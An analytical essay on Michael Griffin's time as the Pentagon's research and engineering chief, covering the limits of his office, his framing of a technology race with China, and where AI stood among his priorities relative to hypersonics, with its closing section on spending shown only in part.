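# Michael Griffin on Military AI and Technology Competition with China

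## Griffin's career and the powers of the Pentagon's research chief

Michael D. Griffin (born 1949) is an American physicist and aerospace engineer who ran NASA from 2005 to 2009. From February 2018 to July 2020 he was Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering (R&E), which made him the Pentagon's chief technology officer as the US military was shifting its focus from terrorism to China and Russia. Artificial intelligence was one of his roughly ten technology priorities. Congress had only just created the post, and its powers were much narrower than the title suggests.

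Griffin worked on missile defense early in his career. In the 1980s he joined the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's program to stop nuclear missiles in flight, and he later became deputy for technology at the organization that ran it. According to his official biography in *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation* (2019), the transcript of a House Armed Services Committee hearing on April 17, 2018, he played a key role in several space tests, including the first interception in space of a ballistic missile whose engine was still burning.

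Some thirty years later, Griffin still thought this kind of defense was practical. At his confirmation hearing in January 2018, he called it "very feasible" to shoot missiles down from aircraft during the boost phase, the first minutes of flight while the rocket is firing, and said it had been feasible many years earlier, according to Defense News' *Griffin interested in airborne missile defense* (2018). He also backed directed energy weapons, which use lasers or microwaves instead of projectiles. Griffin tended to attribute the lack of such systems to the country's failure to decide on them, while a skeptic might have said that nobody yet knew how to build them.

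Griffin had been president of In-Q-Tel, which invests in young technology companies on behalf of the CIA, and had an office among Silicon Valley's venture capital firms. He came away with a relaxed view of failure. At a hearing on April 18, 2018, he told senators that nine out of ten such companies fail, and should, because they were experiments that did not work, but that the tenth may become Google Earth. The Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript of the hearing, *Accelerating New Technologies to Meet Emerging Threats* (2020), is also the fullest source for his view of the new office. He seems to have encountered the opposite attitude at NASA. He said he had seen many of the same habits there that he now found at the Pentagon, above all treating any mistake in a new development as an offense.

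### What Congress created

Before 2018 the Pentagon's research chief was an assistant secretary. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Stephen P. Welby* (2015), which contains the nominee's written answers, describes the assistant secretary as a chief technology officer who advised the Secretary of Defense and the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics. The under secretary ranked above the assistant secretary, and his office handled both research and weapons buying. Congress split that office in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2017. From February 1, 2018, one under secretary was responsible for research and engineering and another for acquisition and sustainment, which means buying weapons and keeping them in working order.

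The Pentagon had an under secretary with the same title from 1977 to 1986, but the law behind Griffin's post was new. It is now section 133a of title 10 of the US Code. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Emil Michael*, the questionnaire for a later nominee, the holder must come from civilian life and have an extensive background in technology, science or engineering, as well as experience managing complex programs. The committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Michael Griffin* (2018) call the reforms of those two years the most sweeping since Congress last reorganized the department in 1986. Asked whether he supported them, Griffin answered only "yes."

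Members of Congress wanted a senior official who would work solely on the next generation of technology. Mac Thornberry, who chaired the House committee, said the new under secretary would be the department's main driver of innovation. Griffin said a separate organization could carry out advanced development before a weapon entered production, when mistakes were still cheap.

Some senators were not sure that the split would have this effect. At the confirmation hearing, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Nominations* (2018), Elizabeth Warren pointed out that the Pentagon already struggled to move inventions from the laboratory into use, and worried that separating research from acquisition would make this worse. Angus King was also concerned that work once overseen by one official would now have to be handed off between two. Griffin replied that his office would carry development further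 than research offices usually did, up to prototypes that soldiers and pilots could operate, so that the buyers would know what they were getting. He had precedents in the F-117 stealth fighter and the Global Positioning System. The F-117 began with six operational prototypes, which took 32 months. GPS began with a couple of prototype satellites and ground tests, and the Air Force then took it over smoothly.

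This is a reasonable answer to half of the worry, because the examples show that a handoff can go well when the prototype is good. But they all predate the split, so they cannot show that two under secretaries would manage it better than one.

The best-known organization under the new office was DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk research that may take years to produce anything usable. Griffin also oversaw the Missile Defense Agency and the department's laboratories. His office included the Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new uses for existing weapons, and the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, which buys from commercial technology companies.

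Griffin drew his priorities from the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which Defense Secretary Jim Mattis released that January. It made competition with China and Russia the Pentagon's main concern, after some fifteen years in which wars against insurgents and terrorists had come first. It also singled out technologies that might change how wars are fought, including artificial intelligence, autonomy, directed energy and hypersonic weapons, which are missiles or gliders that fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver on the way to the target. Griffin regretted that he had no hand in writing the strategy. He told the House Armed Services Committee that he was seldom a fan of government assessments but that this one gave him his "marching orders". It also fitted his outlook, since he had taken the label "unreconstructed cold warrior" as a compliment. He made hypersonic weapons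 his first priority. His goal was what he called technical overmatch, a lead large enough that American forces would never have to face an even fight.

### The power to persuade

On April 17, eight weeks after Griffin started the job, Representative Mike Rogers asked him how he was finding the broad and sweeping powers that Congress had granted. Griffin answered that they were "more broad and sweeping powers to offer advice." He said he had little authority to control what was done and would have to rely on persuasion.

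The next day Senator Martin Heinrich asked him to explain. Griffin told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the office could not direct funding or programs, or set the programs' direction. That left it with legal authority only to advise. Yet in his opening statement, less than an hour earlier, he had said that he fully intended to set the department's technical direction and that this meant more than recommending a path.

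Griffin did not explain how this limit fit with his authority over the agencies that reported to him. It probably mattered most for the research programs of the Army, Navy and Air Force, which Heinrich had asked about. Under the laws of 2017 and 2018, the services ran most programs from day to day, and the Secretary's own staff kept only a few. Griffin could ask DARPA to work on something, and he could object if a service then declined to build it.

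Griffin wanted to oversee programs as an industrial vice president would, while the services ran them. He called himself an unabashed supporter of leaving program management to the services and said the Secretary's office was generally the wrong place for it. In a company, as he described it, each program has a manager, and a vice president above all the managers leaves them alone until one goes off track. The vice president can then tell the manager to keep the program but do something else, "because I am the boss and I said so." Griffin had run two companies and said he ran neither by committee. At the Pentagon, this approach meant controlling the funding and general direction of programs, with plenty of consultation before a binding decision. Heinrich agreed with the aim, at least to the extent that the services should carry out whatever strategic direction Griffin set.

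The comparison is helpful but omits a second limit, which Griffin had described to the House a day earlier. A four-star general worried about swarms of small drones had asked him, half rhetorically, why he could not have money to buy a few drones and let his people break some while they worked out a defense. Griffin had to tell him that neither a four-star general nor an under secretary had the power to send money for that.

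Representative Austin Scott was skeptical and asked to see the legal language that prevented the purchase, which he thought the committee would gladly remove. Griffin said that no language prohibited the purchase, but none allowed it either, and officials presume they may not do anything without documented permission. Scott called this a cultural problem. Griffin agreed up to a point, but added that he could spend money only for the purposes for which Congress had authorized and appropriated it, and that any other spending would by definition be improper.

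Griffin was constrained because the services controlled their own programs and because money reached the Pentagon already assigned to particular uses. The authority of a vice president would have solved only the first problem. A company's vice president can move this year's budget to a better idea, but an under secretary with every power Griffin wanted would still have needed Congress to write looser appropriations. Griffin went on to ask for these, as did his fellow witness Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. Schmidt suggested a modest pot of money with a review every six months. Thornberry was interested but expected trouble persuading the members who control appropriations.

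### Why new weapons took so long

Griffin thought the Pentagon had enough inventors but was slow, and he traced much of the slowness to the order in which it did things. Under its rules, a program had to have written requirements before it could invite companies to bid. Griffin said this was backwards because engineers can't write a sensible specification for the production version until they have built something, tried it with a real user and found out where it breaks.

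Griffin also argued that a process meant to produce new weapons rewards officials for specifying old ones. An official who must write the requirements first, and who will be blamed if the program misses them, will ask only for what already looks achievable. Griffin said he would do the same, because requiring something he could not get would be insane.

William Roper, the nominee to run Air Force acquisition, appeared beside Griffin at the January hearing and blamed the same process for nearly the opposite fault. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that rigid requirements often demanded things the available technology could not deliver, so that a program needed "too many miracles" to succeed. The cancelled programs that Senator James Inhofe listed that morning seem to fit Roper's account better than Griffin's. The Army's Future Combat Systems had spent $20 billion before the Pentagon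 abandoned it, and timid requirements probably don't explain a loss of that size. Both faults may exist in different programs. The two men agreed on prototypes as a remedy, and these would help with either fault because they show what is possible before anyone commits to a number.

Griffin also complained that the department was slowed by a belief, which had grown up over recent decades, that any error in development should be punished. He thought laws and regulations were mostly not the cause. The threat of punishment leads a rational program manager to do everything possible to keep each step from going wrong, which means more analysis and fewer tests. After a successful Navy test of a long-range hypersonic weapon, Griffin asked when he could have the next one, and why people were talking about 18 months or two years when it could be August. He wanted fewer people to have a say before a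 test could go ahead, not fewer engineering tests. Thornberry conceded that Congress had contributed to the problem by complaining whenever something failed.

Griffin said the department's hardest problem was the "valley of death", the Pentagon's name for the gap between a technology that works in the laboratory and a system that troops can use. He explained that inventors are rarely experts in field operations, and program managers have urgent problems of their own. A manager who must choose between a promising new capability and a delivery that is already due will nearly always pay for the delivery. Griffin proposed setting up offices solely to move technology across the gap, a job he thought belonged neither to DARPA nor to program managers. Small companies also could not afford the staff to satisfy the Pentagon's auditors. Griffin told the House Armed Services Committee that the government,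 by trying so hard to account for every penny, shut out the firms with the best ideas.

Griffin wanted a laser weapon of about 100 kilowatts on an Army vehicle within a few years, one of 300 kilowatts on an Air Force tanker in five or six, and a megawatt-class laser in space within ten. Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research center, had demonstrated only 35 kilowatts of controlled power with one of the two designs he thought most promising. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that senators should hold it against him if he did not deliver the 100-kilowatt weapon within a few years, but that it would not be a failure if his people tested two laser concepts in the desert and one of them did not work.

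This standard is stricter than it sounds because it names a power level and a rough date. It was also a sensible reply to doubts about directed energy, which even Rogers, a strong supporter, described as having been five years away forever. Its weakness is the long wait. Griffin said that everything depended on whether the department could persist, and an official who answers only for the end goal has to still be in office when it is due. Under his own ten-year schedule, the megawatt laser was due in about 2028, but he left the Pentagon in July 2020.

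## Griffin's argument that the United States is in a technology race with China

Griffin asked Congress to be patient with failed tests and to move quickly on nearly everything else because of China. He made this case four times in April 2018, at a conference on the 9th, at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, on the 13th, and before House and Senate committees on the 17th and 18th. He concluded that the United States was again in a long contest with rival great powers and had to regain a technological lead so large that nobody would want to fight the country.

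### How the argument runs

Griffin, who was working in the Pentagon when the Berlin Wall fell, starts his argument with the end of the Cold War. He was cynical at the time about the "peace dividend", the savings that politicians expected from a smaller military, and about the mergers that left only a few very large defense companies. In the Hudson Institute's *Regaining the Strategic Advantage in an Age of Great Power Competition*, the transcript of the April 13 event, he said that the United States had been "on holiday for 25 years". Five days later he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that winners never learn anything and losers always do. He said China had used those years to work out how to be a superpower: "We gave them the playbook, and they are executing." He considered terrorism a hard and urgent problem but, unlike China and Russia, not a threat to the nation's existence.

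Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, gave a different explanation at a hearing on June 21, 2018, transcribed in the committee's *Military Technology Transfer* (2018). He said the Second World War had wrecked every other industrial country, so American dominance afterwards was highly unusual and the rest of the world was always going to catch up. Both accounts can be partly true, but if Smith is mostly right, some of the old lead is gone for good, whereas harder work should restore it if the holiday caused the loss. Griffin did not say how much of the loss he attributed to each cause.

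His next premise, as he told the House Armed Services Committee on April 17, was that technology and scientific talent were now available all over the world. When everyone can get the same technology, the advantage goes to whoever turns it into working weapons first, and he said that America's rivals were building and testing prototypes far faster than the Pentagon. This premise turns his complaints about slow procurement into a claim about national survival. It also means that no lead can last very long, so a country that wins by being quick has to stay quick indefinitely. Griffin seems to have accepted this. When asked how to stay ahead, he usually said that Americans would have to work harder and run faster.

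Griffin also told the senators that the United States would need technical overmatch because "we will never win a man-to-man conflict with the Chinese." When the moderator at the Hudson Institute brought up the much larger American defense budget, he replied that the United States spent its money so inefficiently that its real lead was smaller than the budget gap. He added that a defender has to cover every theater all the time, while an attacker can pick the weakest point.

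Griffin's last premise is that America's ability to deter its adversaries depends on a significant technical edge, as he had said in January in the *Statement of Michael D. Griffin* (2018) that opened his confirmation hearing. At the Hudson Institute he called the pursuit of parity "intellectually bankrupt". He argued that when two sides are nearly equal, a small gain can decide a war, and the side that makes the gain will be tempted to use it while it lasts. He wanted dominance instead, and said Mattis wanted it by 2028. He admitted that this would be very expensive, but thought the expense trivial compared with that of another world war. The last one killed 50 to 60 million people, by the estimates he had found.

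Griffin did not think money alone would be enough. He told the senators that for decades, whoever was president, both parties had agreed on containing the Soviet Union and winning. He made the "unreconstructed cold warrior" remark in this context; a political adversary had meant the label as an insult. He said that if the country could recover the earlier way of thinking, it would never have to fight, because its rivals would not want to take it on. He held this view for the rest of his time in office. In the *Statement of Michael D Griffin* (2019), for a House subcommittee that March, he described adversaries investing doggedly to "win the long game". A year later he was still saying that the nation had to accept the return of a Cold War-like situation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

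Deterrence is probably the weakest step in Griffin's argument, because the same reasoning applies to China. If the United States cannot feel safe at parity, China is unlikely to feel safe when it is far behind, and it has good reason to keep building. Griffin's own advice on hypersonic weapons was to "see their hand and raise them one," which is how arms races escalate. His answer was that America wants to defend a stable international order and China wants to replace it, so an American lead is less dangerous than a Chinese one. But an American lead would reassure Chinese planners only if they believed this. The Cold War is also an awkward model for dominance, because the two sides' nuclear forces were roughly equal for much of its second half and they still did not fight each other.

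### What Griffin said about AI

Almost everything above concerns military technology in general. Griffin said much less about AI, and he was more tentative about it.

Griffin made his most direct remarks on April 9, at a conference on the future of war organized by Arizona State University and the think tank New America. "There might be an artificial intelligence arms race, but we're not yet in it," he said, according to the defense technology outlet C4ISRNET. He added that America's adversaries understood very well what machine learning might do for them, and that it was time Americans did too. C4ISRNET presented his remarks as a warning that the United States was on the sidelines of an "ongoing" race, which is a stronger claim than he had made.

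The Pentagon's own account of the speech, Broadway's (2018) *DoD Official Highlights Value of Artificial Intelligence to Future Warfare*, is even milder. It reported that Griffin called AI an infant, not a mature adult. He thought it might bring real advantages and that the United States could not let others be the only ones to exploit them. He also described AI as a discipline to add to national defense without giving up any existing ones.

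By April 18, Griffin sounded firmer. He had told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AI was critical and that "If there is going to be a leader, we need to be that leader." But when Senator Gary Peters of Michigan suggested that being first in AI might be "everything", Griffin replied that he did not want to get overly occupied with "the new shiny object".

He then discussed trucks, saying that 52 percent of casualties in theater were soldiers delivering food, fuel and other supplies. An unmanned vehicle could do that job with a fairly simple driving algorithm, since it would not have to deal with pedestrians or road signs. His example at the Hudson Institute was defense against drone swarms. The crew of a Second World War bomber could probably deal with six attacking fighters but not with 106. He hoped that an AI system could learn to rank incoming drones by their distance, speed and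 apparent target. The Pentagon would have wanted both systems even if China had no AI program.

### The evidence on hypersonics and on AI

Griffin told the House Armed Services Committee that China had a "pretty mature" hypersonic system for non-nuclear strikes at ranges of several thousand kilometers, which he considered the most significant advance by any adversary. The missiles could come from any direction, and American defenses would not see them until they were within several hundred kilometers. At the Hudson Institute, he said they fly above the reach of air defenses and below the reach of missile defenses. They could therefore threaten the aircraft carriers the United States relies on to project power across the Pacific, and the United States had neither a comparable weapon nor a defense. An American president might then have to choose between accepting Chinese aggression and using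 nuclear weapons.

Griffin was speaking in public and kept the numbers vague. On April 17 he called the system mature, but a day later he told the senators that China "has fielded or can field, is close to fielding" such weapons, which leaves unclear whether China had already fielded any. Still, these are claims about a weapon, so someone with the right access could check them.

Griffin offered no comparable evidence for AI. He did not name a Chinese system, a test or a military task that Chinese AI did better. Others gave more concrete evidence. Eric Schmidt told the House committee that China was investing very heavily in AI and had publicly announced the goal of leading the world by 2030. Peters said that the Chinese were working on it at a feverish pace. At the June hearing, Anthony Schinella, the US intelligence community's senior analyst for military issues, listed AI among the technologies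 that China was prioritizing in its investments and acquisitions. These statements are evidence of China's investment and ambition and were good reason to pay attention, but they do not show that China was ahead.

Griffin may have had less evidence to cite on AI, since in 2018 it was not a weapon that anyone could watch on a test range. In June, Representative Don Bacon asked him at the House Armed Services Committee how the United States compared with Russia in robotics, and Griffin said he did not believe he knew. He added that the Pentagon was "a small player" next to commercial industry in autonomy, machine learning and robotics. He did not think this was a bad thing, because American industry was the country's biggest asset for national security. His answers suggest that the gap he saw in AI was between the Pentagon and American companies, rather than between the United States and China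 as in hypersonics. The "we" who had not yet joined the race probably meant the Defense Department, not the country.

### A Cold War stance toward companies and students

The June hearing was about how China acquires American technology, legally and illegally. Thornberry cited an estimate that stolen intellectual property cost $300 billion a year. Schinella put Chinese investment in US technology at about $40 billion over the decade to 2017, and China's own research spending in 2017 at $279 billion, more than 70 percent above its 2010 level.

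Griffin told the House Armed Services Committee that the pattern worried him more than any single theft. The government reviewed foreign purchases of American companies one at a time, never together. It also ignored what an owner could do with ordinary access. Every firm runs networked software, and each update opens another way into American networks, so a Chinese purchase could matter even if the firm made nothing of military interest.

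He compared this with the Cold War, when a commercial deal with the Soviet Union was unthinkable. He thought it was in America's interest to make cooperation easier for allies and harder for China. He also asked whether the country wanted to keep admitting 30,000 Chinese doctoral students in science and engineering, which it had never done with Soviet students. He added, "It is not for me to say", but pointed out that a series of separate decisions had produced a strategy nobody had chosen.

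Despite this disclaimer, the question was not neutral. The Air & Space Forces Magazine headline, *Griffin Says China Should be Subject to Cold War-like Restrictions*, presented it as a recommendation. Ambrose (2018), in *DOD R&D Chief Mike Griffin Suggests US Consider Cold War Stance*, read it as a suggestion to consider limiting the number of Chinese students. The government had already begun to shorten some visas for Chinese citizens in sensitive fields. Ambrose also reported warnings from university associations and the American Association for the Advancement of Science that visa restrictions could damage American research. Representative Judy Chu objected that another hearing that month had portrayed all Chinese students and scholars as potential spies.

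Representative Rick Larsen also challenged the comparison. He said the witnesses threw around the phrase "whole of government" "like candy at a parade", yet none of them could say how trade policy fitted in. He reminded them that during the Cold War the United States had also fought for open markets and made human rights one of its top priorities. Larsen was asking why, if Griffin wanted to revive the resolve of that period, he would bring back only its restrictive policies. Griffin did not reply, though later in the hearing he called the openness of American society one of the country's best assets.

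Griffin's account of hypersonics is also hard to reconcile with a policy focused on preventing theft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported him as saying that China had combined American research with stolen information and a lot of money. In the hearing transcript, he gives a simpler reason the United States fell behind. It had pioneered the field, decided that no threat required such weapons, and stopped: "We could have. We just chose not to." Tighter rules on students and investment would not have changed that decision.

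Griffin was warmer toward foreign students in his written answers. After the April 18 hearing, Heinrich asked in writing how the Pentagon could make better use of foreign scientists trained in the United States. Griffin told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the department had long benefited from foreign students, who teach undergraduates and make impressive discoveries. He said it should keep hiring the best minds from around the world while keeping "a reasonable balance" to prevent unintended transfers of knowledge. After the June hearing, he similarly told Representative Jackie Speier that he wanted to work with universities on the threats while keeping access to bright students from abroad.

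Griffin could, without contradiction, welcome foreign students in general, worry about Chinese students in particular, and leave the balance to somebody else, but these positions conflict sharply in practice. By the figure Thornberry cited, Chinese citizens made up a quarter of all graduate students in science and engineering at American universities. A Cold War policy toward them would have removed much of the talent that Griffin praised to Heinrich. He never said how many he would admit or in which fields, so it is hard to tell what he meant by a "reasonable balance." Staff often draft written answers of this kind, so his spoken remarks may be the better guide to his instincts.

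### Objections to the arms-race frame

Some scholars reject the idea of an AI arms race. Heather Roff (2019), in *The Frame Problem*, argued that AI is not itself a weapon, so competition to develop and adopt it is not an arms race, and that calling it one could make real conflict more likely. This objection counts more against the term "arms race" than against Griffin's argument, and a defender of Griffin can grant most of it. Engines and radio were not weapons either, yet armies that used them well beat armies that did not. Griffin's argument requires only that the speed of military adoption matters, and he had himself described AI as a discipline rather than an armament.

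Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, also denied that there was an arms race but thought that military competition in AI was still dangerous. Militaries that believe they are racing may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems, and faster warfare may erode human control. This argument is harder for Griffin to answer, since he held that speed decides the contest. His best reply is that he wanted more tests, held earlier, so that weapons would fail in trials rather than in battle. That works well for a laser but less well for machine learning, because a system can pass every trial and then fail in conditions that nobody thought to include.

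Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that the language of a race can encourage shortcuts on safety and raise the risk of conflict, even if nobody is racing. They looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation. China had already announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and more careful language in Washington would not have made China drop it, but that goal did not amount to a plan to attack anyone. Their warning applies more strongly to AI than to hypersonics, where Griffin could at least describe the weapon he wanted to match.

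### The contest since 2025

Griffin's view of China is now the ordinary view in his old office. In late 2025 Emil Michael, who by then held Griffin's former post, confirmed to reporters that China was his "pacing threat", the rival against which the Pentagon measures itself, according to Breaking Defense's *China threat still drives Pentagon R&E despite counternarcotics focus*. He also thought it was probably inadvisable to send aircraft carriers into the Taiwan Strait, which is close to what Griffin had feared in 2018. Michael's priorities were drones, hypersonics, directed energy and AI.

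Michael was more specific than Griffin about where each side was ahead. He said that the United States and its allies led in the advanced chips that AI depends on, and that China was racing to catch up. China already dominated the world supply of the simpler parts needed to build drones in large numbers, such as batteries and brushless motors.

Some lawmakers want to talk to China as well as compete with it. DiMolfetta and Robles (2026) reported in *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI* that Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, called for "permanent, serious" dialogue with Beijing on AI in November 2026. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party, like Americans, does not want rogue AI agents hacking its computer systems and water authorities. Such dialogue has a Cold War precedent. Washington and Moscow kept a hotline and negotiated limits on their nuclear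 weapons while they competed, which Griffin did not mention when he asked senators to revive the resolve of that era.

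## Where AI stood among Griffin's modernization priorities

AI was on every list of priorities Griffin gave Congress between January 2018 and March 2019, but he never called it his top priority. When he ranked technologies aloud, he put hypersonic weapons first and directed energy next. His written lists are harder to interpret because he kept changing what was on them and the order usually meant little.

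### How the list changed

Griffin gave the first version of his priorities in his opening statement at his confirmation hearing on January 18, 2018, when he asked for "new and aggressive investment" in eight areas. Autonomous systems came first and AI second. Hypersonics was fifth, after space defense and electronic warfare. The last three were advanced computing, strategic weapons, and the command and control of nuclear forces.

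His answers to the senators that morning had a different emphasis. He singled out hypersonics, directed energy, missile defense and trusted microelectronics, according to *DOD Nominees Griffin and Roper Outline Defense Technology Needs at Hearing* (Thomas, 2018). He said China had flown about 20 times as many hypersonic test vehicles as the United States over a comparable period, and asked why the United States was allowing that to happen.

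By April 17, Griffin had ten priority areas. His prepared statement for the House Armed Services Committee divided them into five military missions (networked command and communications, space, missile defense, cybersecurity and nuclear modernization) and five technologies (hypersonics, directed energy, machine learning, quantum science and microelectronics). Autonomous systems, electronic warfare and advanced computing were no longer listed separately.

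Griffin revised the list again for a House subcommittee on March 28, 2019. He now named, in order, hypersonics, directed energy, space, autonomy, cyber, quantum science, microelectronics, biotechnology, AI and machine learning, and fully networked command, control and communications. He had restored autonomy, added biotechnology, and dropped missile defense and nuclear modernization. Missile defense, though off the list, was still very well funded. The Missile Defense Agency requested $9.4 billion for fiscal 2020, more than two and a half times DARPA's request.

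| Occasion | Number of areas | Place of AI | Place of hypersonics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation hearing, January 2018 | 8 | 2nd | 5th |
| Prepared statement to the House committee, April 2018 | 10 | 8th | 6th |
| Written answer after the same hearing | 10 | 6th | 4th |
| Prepared statement to a House subcommittee, March 2019 | 10 | 9th | 1st |

The two middle rows are the best evidence that the order was not a ranking. After the April hearing, Representative Susan Davis asked Griffin which defense issues Congress should have technology assessments on, and he gave her the same ten areas in a different order. His prepared statement for that hearing separately lists the technologies that would win future wars, with AI third and hypersonics last, although he had publicly called hypersonics his top priority six weeks earlier.

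The March 2019 list may be a partial exception. Its first two entries, hypersonics and directed energy, match what Griffin had told the House Armed Services Committee, where he placed directed energy "right behind" the hypersonic threat among his concerns. But the order of the remaining entries does not establish that he thought biotechnology, listed eighth, was more important than AI, listed ninth.

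### What Griffin told Congress about AI in 2019

The March 2019 statement has separate passages on seven of the ten areas, including AI. Griffin began by noting that DARPA had started work on AI almost 60 years earlier and had developed the expert-system technology now used in tax-preparation software. Through its new AI Next campaign, worth $2 billion over several years, DARPA would improve the current "second wave" of AI (systems that learn from data) and look for a third. He expected the research to make AI more accurate, less brittle and a more reliable partner for human operators. DARPA and other parts of his office were also working with the new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to put existing AI to use.

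Most of Griffin's passage on AI concerns weaknesses that researchers still had to fix, and he did not predict that the technology would transform warfare. He was more skeptical about quantum computers, which he thought were many years away "despite media hype".

Griffin's plan for the office suggests that AI mattered more to him than its ninth place implies. Each priority had an assistant director, who acted as a portfolio manager for the whole department and advised on budgets and programs. Most of these officials worked within one of the office's two main divisions, but the assistant director for AI would report directly to Griffin and his deputy because the field was important and cut across so many others.

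Griffin also cited AI in arguing against broad export controls. He believed decades of restrictions on aerospace technology had worked in the short term but eventually led other countries, including allies, to develop their own products and sell them in markets American firms had left. He feared the government would repeat this with AI and microelectronics. He advised against walling off AI, though he said the country "may want to protect certain data sets".

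This is somewhat at odds with the Cold War restrictions he had contemplated in June 2018. He still wanted some controls on China and more counterintelligence work at universities. But he now pointed out that China sent its students to America rather than the reverse, and said he would truly begin to worry when others no longer wanted what Americans had. He seems to have trusted an open market more than a closed one, at least for AI.

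### Hypersonics first or AI first

Griffin ranked hypersonics first among his priorities on March 6, 2018, in his first public comments as under secretary. Defense News' *Hypersonics 'highest technical priority' for Pentagon R&D head* (2018) reported that he apologized to everyone who championed some other technology. He said he did not disagree with them, "But there has to be a first, and hypersonics is my first." He argued that hypersonic missiles could keep American carriers out of a war. He held to the ranking, and by August the Pentagon had brought the Army, Navy and Air Force into a joint effort to develop the weapons, according to Kreisher's *Hypersonic Technology Becomes a Top Pentagon Priority* (2018).

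Representative Robert Wittman read Griffin's March remark back to him at the House Armed Services Committee's April 17 hearing. When Representative Elise Stefanik later asked how the United States could stay ahead of China in AI, Eric Schmidt borrowed the phrase, saying that hypersonics was Griffin's first among a number of firsts but that for Schmidt himself, AI came first.

Schmidt based his case on the changes he expected AI to bring to everything from personnel and logistics to combat. In his written statement he compared it with nuclear weapons, and then with precision munitions and stealth, as a technology that could secure American military supremacy for a generation. He also thought that military hardware would become a commodity, as computers had, and that the advantage would come from software and data. He believed that unless the Pentagon built a common foundation for AI, it would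 soon reach a point after which it could not catch up.

Griffin and Schmidt were to some extent answering different questions, so both could be right. Griffin was asking which gap could lead to defeat in a war in the next few years, and Schmidt was asking which technology would matter most over the century. Each also gave priority to the field he knew best. Griffin had spent much of his career on missiles and missile defense, while Schmidt still advised Google's parent company and admitted that his industry was "gaga over AI". Schmidt's claim about a point of no return is the least convincing part of his argument, because he didn't say when that point would come or how to tell whether the Pentagon had passed it.

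Griffin's order of priorities can also be defended without claiming that hypersonics mattered more than AI, because private companies were already spending heavily on AI and no commercial market was going to pay for a hypersonic missile. At the January hearing, William Roper had told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AI and autonomy were commercial technologies that had sped up, whereas the government had to develop hypersonics and directed energy itself and had slowed down there compared with China. Senator Jack Reed divided Griffin's job in much the same way, with the Pentagon leading in fields like hypersonics and undersea warfare and keeping up with the commercial world in AI and biotechnology.

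In a written answer to Representative Mike Gallagher, Griffin told the House Armed Services Committee that software's share of venture capital had risen from 55 percent in 2006 to 92 percent in 2017. Hardware can take 8 to 12 years to develop, longer than most venture investors will wait. Schmidt, answering the same question, also worried that the country was underfunding hardware, and mentioned batteries, microelectronics and drone swarms. Even someone who thought AI mattered most could therefore want additional government money to go to other technologies.

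However, companies can supply AI methods but not the Pentagon's data, a gap in the argument that Schmidt had identified at the hearing. He said the department had a great deal of data that it had either never stored or had left in systems whose programmers had died. Before anyone could train a model on this data, the department would have to collect it, label it and move it to modern cloud computing. Most of its contractors weren't yet capable of AI work either. Companies weren't going to fix these problems unprompted, so their investment in AI justifies spending less on AI research, but not less on preparing the Pentagon to use AI.

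Griffin did not dispute any of this. He told Representative Rick Larsen that the department was trying to build up AI for defense problems, not commercial ones, and that he expected specialists to find the defense problems attractive. He and Schmidt both wanted a central AI office. Schmidt also approved of the list of priorities itself, since a few broad, funded categories would show venture capitalists where to invest.

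Griffin and Schmidt agreed most strongly about speed. The technology each man favored would have had to go through the same slow acquisition system. In March, Griffin had said that making that system faster was his top policy priority, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and Schmidt wrote that if he could solve for one variable, it would be speed.

### Driverless trucks before driverless cars

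Griffin gave his warning about the "new shiny object" the next day, after Senator Gary Peters told the Senate Armed Services Committee that people had described the self-driving car to him as the moonshot for AI, meaning that once a computer could drive a car safely through Washington or New York, AI would be ready for every industry and for war.

Griffin called AI critical in the same answer, but he objected to starting with the hardest problem. He predicted that the Army would have self-driving vehicles in war zones before self-driving cars appeared on city streets, although the core technology would be the same. He wanted the Pentagon to borrow as much as it could from the car companies. He thought supply trucks might be an "early win" because the department did not have to "solve world hunger with AI" to deliver fuel.

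Griffin's case for the trucks rested on his 52 percent casualty figure and on the driving, which he thought would be simpler than in a city. The figure is the weaker support. Griffin said he had heard Defense Secretary Mattis use the example and was putting numbers on it himself, but he gave no source. He did not name the war or the years, or say whether he was counting the wounded as well as the dead. Even if the figure is right, it is an upper limit on what driverless trucks could prevent, because a valuable convoy may still need armed escorts and somebody has to recover the trucks that break down.

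His claim about the driving is true of some roads. On a desert track between two bases there is little to hit, and if a truck with no one aboard runs into a ditch, the Army loses only the truck and its cargo. But supply routes in Iraq and Afghanistan also ran through towns, where the software could not safely ignore pedestrians. Unlike a New York taxi, a military truck may also face an enemy trying to deceive it or block its way, which Griffin's comparison with city driving left out.

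Griffin said the Pentagon did not yet have the capability. The civilian half of his prediction now looks too pessimistic, since driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. The example still shows how he thought about AI. He began with a job that was killing soldiers and asked how little AI it would require.

Griffin gave AI more prominence when discussing long-term research. When Senator Martin Heinrich asked him in writing which areas of basic science worried him, AI came first among those he particularly wanted to support, ahead of quantum information science and the foundations of hypersonics. He also told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the department was increasing its education funding from fiscal 2019 to support its work in AI, microelectronics, hypersonics and biotechnology.

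### Spending on hypersonics and on AI

The budget figures Griffin gave Congress in 2019 broadly match his stated ranking. He reported a $2.6 billion request for hypersonics in fiscal 2020, equal to almost three quarters of DARPA's entire $3.5 billion request. Planned five-year spending on hypersonics had nearly doubled, from $6 billion to $11.2 billion, and would pay for about 40 flight tests over the next few years.

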